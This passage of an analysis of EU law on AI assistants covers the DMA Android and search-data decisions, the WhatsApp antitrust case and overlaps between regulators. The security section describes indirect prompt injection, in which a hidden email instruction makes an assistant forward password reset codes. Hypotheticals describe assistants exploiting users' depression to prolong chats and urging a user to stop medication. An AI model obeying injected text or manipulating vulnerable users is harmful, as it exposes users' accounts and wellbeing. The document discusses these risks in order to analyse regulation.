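A user might tell a rival assistant to order the usual meal from a restaurant. The assistant starts when it hears its wake word, finds earlier orders in the data that the delivery app shares, opens the app in the background and places the order. If Google blocked any one of these steps, the assistant could not finish the task, which is why the Commission regulated all four groups together.

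Users must consent before an assistant gets access to a feature. For shared app data and structured integration, each app's developer also decides what to make available. In describing screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. An assistant might therefore operate a delivery company's app even if the company never agreed to work with it.

Google must provide free access on all Android devices, including those from other manufacturers. When it adds functions to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must offer them to rivals at the same time. Most of the measures must be part of Android 18 and in place by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

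Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, still listed the case, T-639/26, as pending at the start of December. The action does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so Google has to keep preparing unless the court orders otherwise.

### The security objection

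The most detailed public criticism came from Apple, whose response to the Commission's April draft warned of "profound risks for user privacy, security, and safety" (Apple, 2026). Apple acknowledged that the Android measures do not bind it, but argued that applying them to iPhones would be incompatible with how it designs its products. Apple has an obvious interest in the matter because it is also a gatekeeper with its own operating system and assistant, but its technical concern is serious.

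Apple named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an assistant will read. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise her unread email when one message contains instructions to find her password reset codes and forward them. The model receives her request and the attacker's text together, and may follow both. An assistant that can operate other apps could then send the codes, while one that can only write a summary could do limited damage.

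Apple argued that user consent is a poor defence because people cannot understand and manage permanent permissions for several apps that interact with each other. It also pointed out that encryption does not protect data from software that already has permission to read it. The draft gave Google no clear way to exclude a developer that misbehaved. Apple proposed that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent in the operating system, which would check them and carry them out.

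Apple's proposal would probably be safer than giving every assistant direct access. But rival assistants would then have to work through an agent run by the gatekeeper, and could do only what that agent supported. This would recreate some of the dependence that Article 6(7) aims to remove.

Google says the decision will "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It also argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*).

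The Commission answers that Google may still take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, and that the GDPR and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act continue to apply. The final decision also gives Google more control than the draft did. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the two versions and identifies the certificate for the five restricted features as the main change. A developer may have to show that it has hardened its assistant against the main risks of AI that acts for users, and that it monitors new vulnerabilities. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could immediately harm users.

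Google must publish draft terms for the certificate by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Independent certifiers will take part, but Google approves them and appoints the body that hears appeals.

A Wolters Kluwer commentary argues, contrary to Apple, that the final decision leaves Google too much control over its rivals. The five restricted features are among the most valuable to a rival, so a competitor cannot match Gemini until it has a certificate from a scheme that Google runs. The commentary also says that conditions such as "advanced reasoning capabilities" are hard for the Commission to check. In a March 2025 decision on iPhone features for connected devices, the Commission said that a gatekeeper must not decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7), and that the law allows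 exceptions for integrity but not for security or privacy in general. The commentary suggests that the Commission now considers assistants that act for users riskier than headphones and watches.

That explanation is plausible, and the certificate answers Apple's best objection, that Google could not vet or exclude developers. But the safeguards have gaps. Ambient data is not a restricted feature, so an assistant can receive live sound and pictures without a certificate, under the same consent rules as Google's own services. The scheme also covers only other companies' assistants. Prompt injection is already a risk on Android because Gemini reads screens and operates apps, but more developers will now be able to make mistakes in guarding against it. Much will depend on whether the final terms require a new assessment when an assistant changes significantly.

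The small firm behind the companion app would be unlikely to get screen automation, because its app is not designed to carry out tasks. With the user's consent, though, the DMA might allow the app to listen through the microphone for much of the day, without requiring anyone to check whether this is good for a lonely user. The data protection authority in Lisbon could examine that recording, and the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would apply if the app caused significant harm.

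### Google's search data and rival chatbots

On the same day, the Commission adopted a decision on Google's search data. Article 6(11) requires Google to share anonymised data about queries, rankings, clicks and views with rival search engines on fair terms. This is meant to reduce the advantage Google gains from its scale, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supported the draft measures for that reason.

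Google had offered a dataset since March 2024, but it excluded AI chatbots from the programme and included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the data was also about four and a half months old on average when it arrived. The Commission found that Google had removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and that the dataset had no meaningful uptake.

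Under the decision, chatbots that search the web can receive the data if they meet the conditions on the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data. A provider must have at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. ChatGPT reached two years in October 2026, counting from the launch of its web search. The companion app does not qualify because it does not search the web.

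Recipients may use the data for up to five years to improve their search services. They may not use it to train general-purpose models, profile consumers or systematically copy Google's results. For ChatGPT, auditors will have to distinguish improvements in search from improvements in the model that writes the answers, which could be difficult because OpenAI develops both.

Google objects that it will have to share people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization". The decision requires it to remove account names, IP addresses and exact times, and to leave out very long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names or passwords. Each user must also belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must also keep the data separate from their other data and must not try to identify anyone. They must pass an independent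 audit before they receive any data, another within six months and at least one a year after that.

Combining anonymisation with contracts is reasonable for companies that keep their contracts, but a contract would not bind a hacker who stole the data. The recipients' security therefore matters as much as the anonymisation. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision if tests show that people can be identified. The data will still contain information about people whom others have searched for, so each recipient becomes a controller under the GDPR and answers to data protection authorities for that information.

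Another objection is that the draft would discourage innovation in search. ITIF, a US think tank, made this argument in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026), calling the draft a "huge free riding problem". The final decision limits this risk by excluding Google's algorithms and prohibiting systematic copying, but Google normally recovers only its costs and a reasonable return on the capital used for sharing.

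Sharing is due to start in January 2027. Google has also challenged this decision and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

### What the Commission can ask of an assistant

Under the DMA, the Commission can require Google to give other assistants the same access to Android as Gemini has, to ask for consent before combining personal data, and to make it easy to choose another assistant. The Commission can also demand documents and explanations of algorithms, inspect premises, and fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

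The Commission cannot use the DMA to make Gemini refuse dangerous requests, check its users' ages or test its answers before release. It also cannot use the DMA to order the maker of a rival assistant to fix that assistant, unless the company is itself a gatekeeper.

Under the DMA, safety is mostly a reason to relax a gatekeeper's duties. Google can restrict access to protect the integrity of Android, and it can ask the Commission for an exemption on grounds of public health or public security. Google must also comply with data protection, cybersecurity, consumer and product safety law when carrying out its DMA duties. If a certified assistant followed instructions in a malicious email and emptied a user's bank account, the Commission could examine whether Google had applied the certificate's conditions properly, but any action against the assistant's maker would have to come under another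 law.

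## Competition law: the WhatsApp case and what antitrust can ask

The DMA sets out particular duties for designated companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is much more general. It prohibits any company from abusing a dominant position in a way that may affect trade between member states. An authority that wants to use it has to prove three things in each case:

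1. **The market.** The authority identifies the products that customers treat as substitutes, and the area in which companies compete to sell them.
2. **Dominance.** The company can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. A high market share is evidence of this, and so are obstacles that make it hard for users to leave or for rivals to enter.
3. **Abuse.** Dominance is lawful in itself, but a dominant company may not shut out rivals by methods other than competing on quality and price.

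A company can abuse its dominance in one market by harming competition in another. This matters for assistants because many companies still compete to offer them, while a few control the phones, search engines and messaging apps people use to reach them. The small firm behind the companion app dominates no market, so no authority can act against it under Article 102.

The Commission and the national competition authorities can all apply Article 102. Once the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities lose the power to apply it to the same conduct, unless the Commission leaves their country out of its case.

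### How Meta closed WhatsApp to other assistants

On 30 July 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a case about Meta AI, which Meta had built into WhatsApp without users asking for it. The AGCM suspected Meta of tying, which means using a dominant product to push customers into taking another.

Rival assistants reached WhatsApp users through the WhatsApp for Business API, an interface that lets companies connect their own systems to the app. The API was meant for customer service, but OpenAI and others ran chatbots through it. OpenAI said that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way, as Kirkwood (2026) reports in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*.

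On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms that would close the WhatsApp interface to AI providers from 15 January 2026. According to SCL's *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta's new policy* (2025), the ban applied where AI was the main service. An airline could still use a chatbot to answer its customers, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw their assistants from WhatsApp.

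The AGCM added the new terms to its case on 25 November, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. On 24 December it imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* reports that Meta responded by letting AI providers use WhatsApp in Italy for a fee.

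Meanwhile, on 4 December, the Commission had opened its own investigation, which covered every country in the European Economic Area except Italy. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out the Commission's preliminary case so that the company can reply. Meta readmitted rivals on 4 March, again for a fee. In April the Commission told Meta that it considered the fee to have the same effect as the ban, and it extended the investigation to Italy in cooperation with the AGCM. The Italian authority had acted faster, but the Commission now rejected paid access as a solution.

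Meta then offered a month of free access in May (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. The order lasts until the Commission's final decision or, at the latest, until June 2029 (Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). After the five days had passed, the law firm Steptoe noted that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had complied (*Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*).

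### The test for interim measures

Regulation 1/2003, the procedural law for EU competition cases, allows the Commission to order interim measures if it finds an infringement "at first sight" and the risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition makes action urgent. The "at first sight" standard is lower than the one for a final decision.

The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) summarises how the Commission applied this test. It found that, at first sight, Meta had dominated the market for consumer communication apps since at least January 2023 and had abused that position by refusing access to infrastructure that it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. The Commission considered the matter urgent because smaller companies could still challenge large ones in the growing market for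 assistants, but might not be able to later.

The Commission has used this power only one other time under the current regulation, which dates from 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Kirkwood cites a study for the Commission in which investigations lasted almost four years on average, so the Commission has had many occasions to use interim measures. Some interviewees in the study, including one of the Commission's own case managers, thought the standard of serious and irreparable harm was too demanding.

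The procedure is also slow. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that the Commission takes largely the same steps as in a full case, including access to the file, written replies and a hearing. The Commission took six months from opening its investigation to issuing the order, while the AGCM took a month from widening its case. The Commission has been preparing a revision of the regulation, which Norton Rose Fulbright expected to shorten the procedure but not to lower the standard by much.

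Meta denies that the interface is a key distribution channel for chatbots. The objection has some force for ChatGPT, whose large user base does not depend on WhatsApp. It has less force for small assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which Ribera also named, because fewer people would look for them in an app store. The temporary order also placed only a light burden on Meta, which just had to return to its earlier practice. The case for the order was therefore good, even if it remains uncertain whether access to WhatsApp will determine which assistants succeed.

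### Meta's appeal

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach", according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, and complained that the many European businesses that pay for the interface would subsidise its AI rivals. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, its lawyers at Slaughter and May have announced. The case appears to be still pending as of December. As with Google's challenge to the Android decision, the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

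There is a precedent for such a suspension. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, a company that sells data on medicine sales, to let competitors license its system for dividing Germany into sales areas. According to Steptoe, the court suspended the order within months because the Commission's legal reasoning was open to serious doubt, and the Commission later withdrew it. Meta's position is weaker in one respect, because IMS Health had to give rivals something they had not had before.

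The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the exclusion, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

For its final decision, the Commission will have to prove the abuse to the full standard. Steptoe expects the outcome to depend on whether access is indispensable for rival assistants or merely attractive. The indispensability requirement comes from the Court of Justice's 1998 *Bronner* judgment, which limited dominant companies' duty to share what they had built for themselves. The Court relaxed the requirement in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Under the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025),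 refusing access to a digital platform can be an abuse even if an app could manage without it, provided that the company developed the platform intending to let others use it and access would make the app more attractive.

If this rule covers WhatsApp's interface, the Commission need not prove that any assistant would fail without access. Meta can argue that it opened the interface only to businesses serving their customers, not to companies distributing chatbots. The Commission can answer that the old terms contained no such limit and that Meta let the chatbots in. The Commission has the better argument, but a final decision could still let Meta charge a reasonable fee, even though the interim order does not. The Android Auto judgment allows a dominant company to charge an appropriate amount for building the connection that an outside app needs.

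### Why the Commission did not use the DMA

WhatsApp is also a designated service under the DMA, which has its own provision for interim measures. According to Steptoe, the Commission chose Article 102 because no DMA duty fitted the facts. Article 7 requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services, not to admit assistants. The duty that the Commission used for Android covers operating systems and virtual assistants, but not messaging apps. The Commission can order interim measures under the DMA only if there is, at least at first sight, a breach of a listed duty. Hausfeld suggests that the apparent seriousness of the conduct and the urgency of the case may explain the choice. This is less convincing, because urgency alone cannot explain it when both laws allow interim measures.

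| | Article 102 | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Commission and national competition authorities | Commission |
| Proof | Market, dominance and abuse; "at first sight" is enough for interim measures | A designated service and the breach of a listed duty |
| Speed | No deadline; almost four years on average, but six months for the interim order against Meta | Six months to specify a duty; a target of 12 months for finding a breach |
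| Remedy | Proportionate orders to end the abuse | Compliance with the listed duty, which the Commission can specify in detail |
| Maximum fine | 10% of worldwide turnover | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches |

If the DMA had contained a suitable duty, the Commission would not have had to argue about markets and dominance, but WhatsApp would not necessarily have opened sooner. Google has more than a year to carry out most of the Android decision, whereas Meta had five working days to comply. Article 102 was faster here mainly because Meta only had to reverse a change to its terms. An order to build something new, as on Android, would take longer to carry out under either law.

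### Other antitrust cases

In December 2025 the Commission also opened an investigation into Google's use of other people's content for AI. It asked whether Google uses publishers' articles for its AI search answers without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse without losing their place in Google Search. It also asked whether Google makes similar use of YouTube videos while denying them to competing AI developers. The case concerns the terms on which Google obtains the material, not whether its answers are accurate or safe.

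Tying is a separate issue from the refusal of access, because even if rivals can use WhatsApp, Meta AI still has a place inside the app that they do not. Tying cases can take many years. In 2018 the Commission fined Google for, among other things, tying its search app and browser to Android's app store, and the Court of Justice did not rule on the appeal until July 2026 (CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026)).

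### Refusing access on safety grounds

The Android Auto judgment also shows when a dominant company may refuse access. Enel, an Italian energy group, wanted drivers to use its charging-station app on their cars' screens. Google first replied that it had no template for such apps, and later cited security and limited resources. The AGCM fined it more than €102 million. The Court held that a refusal can be justified if no template exists for that type of app and creating one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible for other reasons. Otherwise the company must develop the template within a reasonable time.

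On WhatsApp, this defence would suit dangers to the service itself. Meta could probably exclude an assistant that sent spam to users' contacts or helped attackers take over accounts. It is less clear that the defence would cover excluding an assistant that urges a depressed user to stop taking medication, because that advice doesn't harm WhatsApp's systems.

An older case involving Hilti, a maker of nail guns, suggests that Meta would struggle with such an argument. Hilti tried to keep customers from using other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. In 1991 the EU court now called the General Court rejected this defence. British law already penalised the sale of dangerous products, and Hilti had never asked the British authorities to act. The court said it was not a dominant company's role to remove products from the market on its own initiative because it considered them dangerous.

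Meta would therefore have to support a refusal with evidence, preferably from before the decision. Google's change of explanation in the Enel case shows why the timing matters, since a reason given only after a complaint looks like an excuse. The most useful evidence would be test results, incident logs and user reports about the particular assistant. Meta would also need to show that it holds Meta AI to the same standard and that a milder measure, such as an age limit or a temporary suspension, would not be enough.

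The October 2025 terms would have been hard to defend in this way. They excluded companies whose main service was AI, however safe their assistants were, but let a retailer use the same underlying model for customer support. The Commission's Android decision under the DMA is more careful, because it lets Google require certificates for some features and sets rules for granting them.

A decision by another authority would be Meta's strongest evidence that removing an assistant was justified. If a market surveillance authority restricted an assistant under the AI Act, Meta could hardly be blamed for removing it. But the Act does not require the maker of an ordinary assistant to test it before release, so an authority may not learn that one is dangerous until it has harmed people. If the companion firm connected its app to WhatsApp, Meta might receive complaints first, while the responsible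 authority might still have no staff or not yet exist.

A broad safety defence would let dominant companies choose their own competitors, a serious risk when they offer a rival product, while a very narrow one would force them to keep serving an assistant they had good reason to think was hurting people. A sensible rule would allow Meta to suspend a single assistant on specific evidence, provided that it promptly told the responsible authority and accepted that authority's conclusion. The courts have not yet decided such a case about an AI assistant.

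Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* points out that the Android Auto ruling also appears to encourage companies to build closed systems, since the easier test applies only to platforms meant for others to use. A company that worries about outside assistants is in a simpler legal position if it never admits any than if it admits them and later removes the dangerous ones.

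The Commission's announcement of the June order mentions no safety conditions for the assistants that return to WhatsApp. Meta can presumably still enforce any general rules on spam and illegal content in its earlier terms. Competition authorities treat quality as something companies compete on, and the Court of Justice has let them consider breaches of data protection law when they assess an abuse. But the authorities cannot use Article 102 to set a minimum safety standard for every assistant on the app.

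The authorities under the other laws are still responsible for that. A small rival that moves into WhatsApp could even see its supervisor under the AI Act change from a national authority to the AI Office, if a chat there counts as "integrated" into a designated platform.

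## What happens when several authorities can act

None of the five laws puts one authority in charge when the same conduct may break several of them. Suppose a company with its EU headquarters in Dublin and a worldwide turnover of €30 billion has built an assistant on its own model, and the Commission has designated the assistant as a very large search engine under the DSA. If the assistant used what it remembers about users' depression to keep them talking, the AI Office could investigate a breach of the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The Commission's DSA officials could ask whether the company had assessed the risk to users' mental well-being, and the Irish DPC could ask whether it had a legal ground for using health data this way. Article 75 of the AI Act keeps national AI authorities out of the case, but it does not affect authorities acting under other laws.

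### The duty to consult

Under Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU and its member states have a duty of sincere cooperation, which means they must assist each other in carrying out the tasks that follow from the treaties. The treaty does not specify whom an official should contact, or when. The Court of Justice made the duty much more concrete in July 2023, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21).

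The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had decided in 2019 that Meta could not make people in Germany accept, as a condition of using Facebook, that it would combine their Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites. It considered the terms an abuse of dominance, largely because they broke the GDPR. Meta objected that only data protection authorities could decide that. The Court held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs the finding to establish an abuse. It must then cooperate with the data protection authorities as follows:

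1. The competition authority checks whether a data protection authority or the Court has already decided on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that decision, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
2. It must consult the data protection authorities if it doubts what an earlier decision covers, or if they are already examining the conduct. It must also consult them if nobody is examining the conduct but it believes that there is a breach. One purpose is to settle whether it should wait for their decision.
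3. The data protection authorities must respond within a reasonable time. They share information that could resolve the doubts or, where appropriate, indicate whether they will begin the GDPR's own cooperation procedure.
4. If they have no objection, or do not respond within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue.

The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German federal and Hamburg data protection authorities and the Irish DPC in autumn 2018, before its decision. None of them was investigating similar facts, and none objected. The Court therefore said that the Bundeskartellamt appeared to have met its duty, but left the final check to the German court.

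These steps let data protection authorities influence another authority's case, but only a decision they have already taken is certain to bind that authority. A data protection authority that responds too slowly can lose this influence. The Court did not define a reasonable time, which leaves room for dispute. But an absolute duty to wait would have been worse, because cross-border GDPR cases can take years.

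The judgment concerned a competition authority that needed to interpret the GDPR, but the DMA High Level Group concludes from it more broadly that the duty of sincere cooperation binds both national and EU authorities when they enforce EU law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) apply this duty to the DSA. Under the guidelines, authorities should consult each other whenever they must examine whether a company complies with rules that another authority supervises, even if the data protection authority has no formal role under the DSA.

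The wider reading is probably right, because the treaty duty is not limited to competition authorities. It is less certain that a court would require the AI Office to follow each of the four steps. In the invented case, DSA officials who wanted to rely on a breach of the GDPR would have to check whether the DPC had decided anything and then contact it. The AI Office could avoid much of this by relying only on the AI Act's ban, which does not depend on whether the company broke the GDPR.

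Authorities consult each other in practice. On 16 April 2026 the Commission invited the EDPB to comment on its draft measures for Google's search data. The Board's chair replied within three weeks (Talus (2026)) and attached comments, including a warning that the measures might not be enough to make data anonymous in other circumstances.

*DMA Regulatory Interplays* (de Streel and Monti, 2026), a paper that had support from Amazon, Apple and Google as well as several regulators, describes an Italian case that went further. The AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, was examining how Google asked users for consent to combine their data. It coordinated with the Commission's DMA officials and consulted Italy's communications and data protection authorities. Google then offered changes designed to satisfy both consumer law and the DMA, so it did not have to redesign its consent screens separately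 for each authority.

### When one team has information that another needs

The AI Office and the officials who enforce the DSA both work for the Commission. Before the July 2026 amendment of the AI Act, neither the AI Act nor the DSA formally required coordination between the two regimes, according to MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem*. Recital 32 of the amendment encourages the AI Office and the DSA officials to coordinate but restricts what they can share. The recital is part of the preamble and has no binding force of its own.

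Recital 32 covers AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine. The "first point of entry" for assessing them is the company's risk assessment, risk-reduction measures and independent audit under the DSA. Officials enforcing the DSA may ask the AI Office for an opinion on any risk assessment under the AI Act and on whether one of the Act's bans applies. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches afterwards.

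For the invented company, officials would therefore first check its DSA risk assessment for the memory feature. This spares the company from explaining the feature twice, at least at the beginning. But the AI Office's power to act afterwards still matters, because the company writes the assessment itself and the assessment concerns large-scale risks. It could easily miss a feature that seriously harmed a few hundred people.

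Under Recital 32, officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a(8) of the AI Act, which is binding, is stricter as worded. Information that the AI Office collects with its powers over products "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation", with no exception for consent. It would make sense to let a company waive a protection that exists for its benefit, as the recital assumes, but it is unclear from the article whether it can. The DSA has a similar restriction on what the Commission obtains through information requests, interviews and inspections.

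Suppose the AI Office obtains an internal test showing that the memory feature makes depressed users talk for much longer, and the DSA officials want to use it as evidence that the company knew about the risk. They can ask the company to agree to this use, but a company facing a fine has little reason to agree unless it would rather deal with one request than two.

DSA officials can also demand the test themselves under the DSA, if they know that it exists. Older competition cases suggest that the AI Office could tell them enough to start their own inquiry. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from one inspection as evidence for a different purpose, but could open a new inquiry to verify what it had happened to learn. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court allowed national authorities to begin their own proceedings because of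 information they could not use as evidence. If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, the restriction mainly causes delay. If it does not, the DSA officials would have to find the test independently or wait until the AI Office published a decision describing it.

There is a good reason for the restriction. Officials who demand documents must state the legal basis and purpose, and a company can defend itself properly only if it knows what it is accused of. But legislators gave the AI Office competence over assistants in very large services so that the Commission could enforce both laws coherently. The consent rule makes that harder, because a company that wants to hide something can refuse consent.

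Under the Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers must give the Commission an audited description of how they profile consumers. The Commission passes it to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), and authorities may also use it to enforce the GDPR without the company's consent. In July, the EDPB (2026) asked the Commission to propose a general legal basis for regulators to share information, including confidential information.

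### Access for fundamental rights bodies

Article 77 of the AI Act lets national bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request any information or documents created or kept under the Act that they need for their own work. On its wording, the article also covers data protection authorities. The request goes to the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay, whether or not the company agrees, and must obtain the material from the company where necessary.

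The 2024 version of Article 77 applied only to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. The European Union removed this limit in July, so the article can now cover ordinary assistants. The benefit may be small at first, because the Act requires little documentation for them. But the article also covers information that an authority has gathered in an investigation.

It is less clear whether a national body can use Article 77 to obtain information from the AI Office. The preamble gives the Office the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority, which suggests that a national body can. Article 75a(8) probably does not prevent this, since giving access under Article 77 is one of the purposes of the Act. If national bodies could not obtain this information, Article 77 would have no effect for ChatGPT and the other assistants that only the AI Office supervises.

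On this reading, the DPC could obtain the internal test from the AI Office for its GDPR case, while the Commission's own DSA officials could not use it without the company's consent. Legislators probably did not intend that result. They wrote Article 77 for national bodies that often lack the technical means to investigate AI, and the DSA officials have strong powers of their own.

### Forums and guidelines

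Authorities that disagree about an assistant can discuss it in several forums, but none can settle a dispute between authorities that enforce different laws.

The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and national authorities on the AI Act and helps them apply it consistently. It can adopt opinions and recommendations, but it cannot take a case away from the AI Office or decide which national authority should act.

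The European Board for Digital Services is made up of the Digital Services Coordinators. The Commission chairs it but has no vote. The Board can support joint investigations and issue opinions, and a coordinator that does not follow an opinion addressed to it must explain why. The Board therefore has some influence over national authorities, but it cannot fine a company or overrule the Commission.

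The EDPB's binding decisions settle disputes only among data protection authorities, so the AI Office could ignore one when it applies the AI Act's own rules. If the Office needed to interpret the GDPR, the duty of sincere cooperation would normally require it to respect the decision.

The DMA High Level Group has the widest membership. The European Commission lists its members as networks of telecoms, data protection, competition, consumer and media authorities. The group gives advice and expertise but takes no decisions on individual companies. At its March 2026 meeting, members exchanged updates on DMA enforcement, particularly on AI and cloud computing, according to the European Commission's *Sixth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2026).

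The group endorsed its paper on AI on 12 December 2025 (European Commission (2025)). The paper identifies overlaps, such as between the DMA's aim of opening up data and the GDPR's aim of limiting its use, and says the laws lack consistent terms for AI. It proposes to explore ways of cooperating, including on enforcement, but has no procedure for deciding which authority should act first. LexBlog considers the paper a good step in identifying the problems, but says it is not yet clear how legislators and authorities will address them.

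The authorities are also writing guidelines on how pairs of laws fit together. The table shows where each set stood in early December 2026.

| Subject | Prepared by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DSA and GDPR | EDPB | Final version adopted on 17 September 2026 |
| DMA and GDPR | Commission and EDPB | Draft from October 2025; final version due by the end of 2026 |
| AI Act and data protection law | AI Office and EDPB | In preparation, apparently with no public draft |
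| Competition law and GDPR | Commission and EDPB | Early stage; stakeholder event on 15 October 2026 |

The guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR are the only finished set. The four public authorities that responded to the consultation on the draft focused on legal certainty, conflicting enforcement and practical cooperation (EDPB 2026). According to the final text, a company that finds systemic risks under the DSA will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. Once OpenAI completes its DSA assessment, the DPC can therefore expect a related document under the GDPR.

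The draft guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR attracted more than 100 responses. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final text in the last quarter of the year. *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (Agence Europe, 2026) reports that a spokesperson repeated this in May. De Streel and Monti criticise the draft for leaving unclear whether a gatekeeper that follows its suggestions can presume that it complies with the law. They also think one paragraph makes consultation between regulators sound optional.

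The planned guidelines on the AI Act matter most for assistants. The EDPB was working on them with the AI Office in October 2025 (EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*). They could clarify, for example, when the AI Office should contact a data protection authority about an assistant's memory. But even final guidelines cannot change the law, and courts can interpret it differently.

### When two punishments are allowed

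If two authorities both want to fine the company, the *ne bis in idem* rule may stop one of them. Under Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, nobody may be tried or punished again in criminal proceedings for an offence of which they have already been finally convicted or acquitted. The Court of Justice looks at the nature and severity of a penalty as well as its legal label, so the rule can cover large administrative fines on companies. It does not normally cover an order to change a product, because that is not a punishment. The DPC could therefore order the invented company to stop using health data while the AI Office ordered it to redesign the feature.

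The Court clarified the rule in two judgments on 22 March 2022. In *bpost* (C-117/20), Belgium's postal regulator had fined the national postal company €2.3 million over discounts it considered discriminatory, but a court annulled the fine because it found no discrimination. Meanwhile, the Belgian competition authority had fined the company about €37.4 million for abusing its dominance through the same discounts.

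The Court held that the rule applies when an earlier decision is final and the facts are the same, even if the two laws protect different interests. A second punishment is still possible under strict conditions:

- The law must provide for both sets of proceedings and leave the essence of the right intact.
- The two laws must pursue different legitimate aims, so that the proceedings address different aspects of the same conduct.
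- Clear and precise rules must make it possible to predict which conduct may lead to two punishments, and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The authorities must have conducted the proceedings in a sufficiently coordinated way and close together in time.
- The penalties taken together must correspond to the seriousness of the offences.

*Nordzucker* (C-151/20) was about two authorities enforcing the same law. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had fined the German sugar producer Südzucker for a cartel. Its decision mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market, and the Austrian competition authority then brought its own case based on that call. The Court held that a second fine would be lawful only if the German decision had not already punished the cartel's effects in Austria, because both authorities were enforcing the ban on cartels for the same purpose.

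National AI authorities supervise the companion app in each of its twenty markets, so the *Nordzucker* judgment could apply to it by analogy. The Spanish authority could then fine the firm for harm in Spain after a Portuguese fine that covered only Portugal, but not after one that covered the firm's conduct throughout the EU.

The *bpost* conditions are harder to apply to the invented company. A DSA fine for a poor risk assessment and an AI Act fine for releasing the harmful feature arguably concern different facts. The company would have a better argument against a second fine if the DPC fined it for using health data to prolong conversations and the AI Office later fined it for exploiting the same users in the same way. The two laws have different aims, but it is debatable whether "clear and precise rules" provide for coordination between the authorities. Recital 32 describes coordination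 only for the DSA, and it is part of a preamble. Joint guidelines on the AI Act and data protection law would help, although guidelines are not legislation either.

The company might also struggle to prove that the authorities had failed to coordinate. Article 75d of the AI Act gives it the right to see the AI Office's file, but not the Office's correspondence with national authorities.

The order in which decisions become final can matter more than the order in which authorities make them. The Italian competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over its manipulated diesel engines, and German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. Volkswagen accepted the German fine, which became final while the Italian one was still under appeal. In 2023 the Court held that the Italian fine could stand only if the conditions for a second punishment were met. A company could therefore have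 an incentive to accept a small fine quickly and then use it to contest a larger one.

Under Recital 15 of the July amendment, member states must also respect the rule when they punish someone both under criminal law and for breaking the AI Act's new bans on sexual material. A person who used an assistant to make sexual images of a neighbour could face both kinds of proceedings.

### Five ceilings, one company

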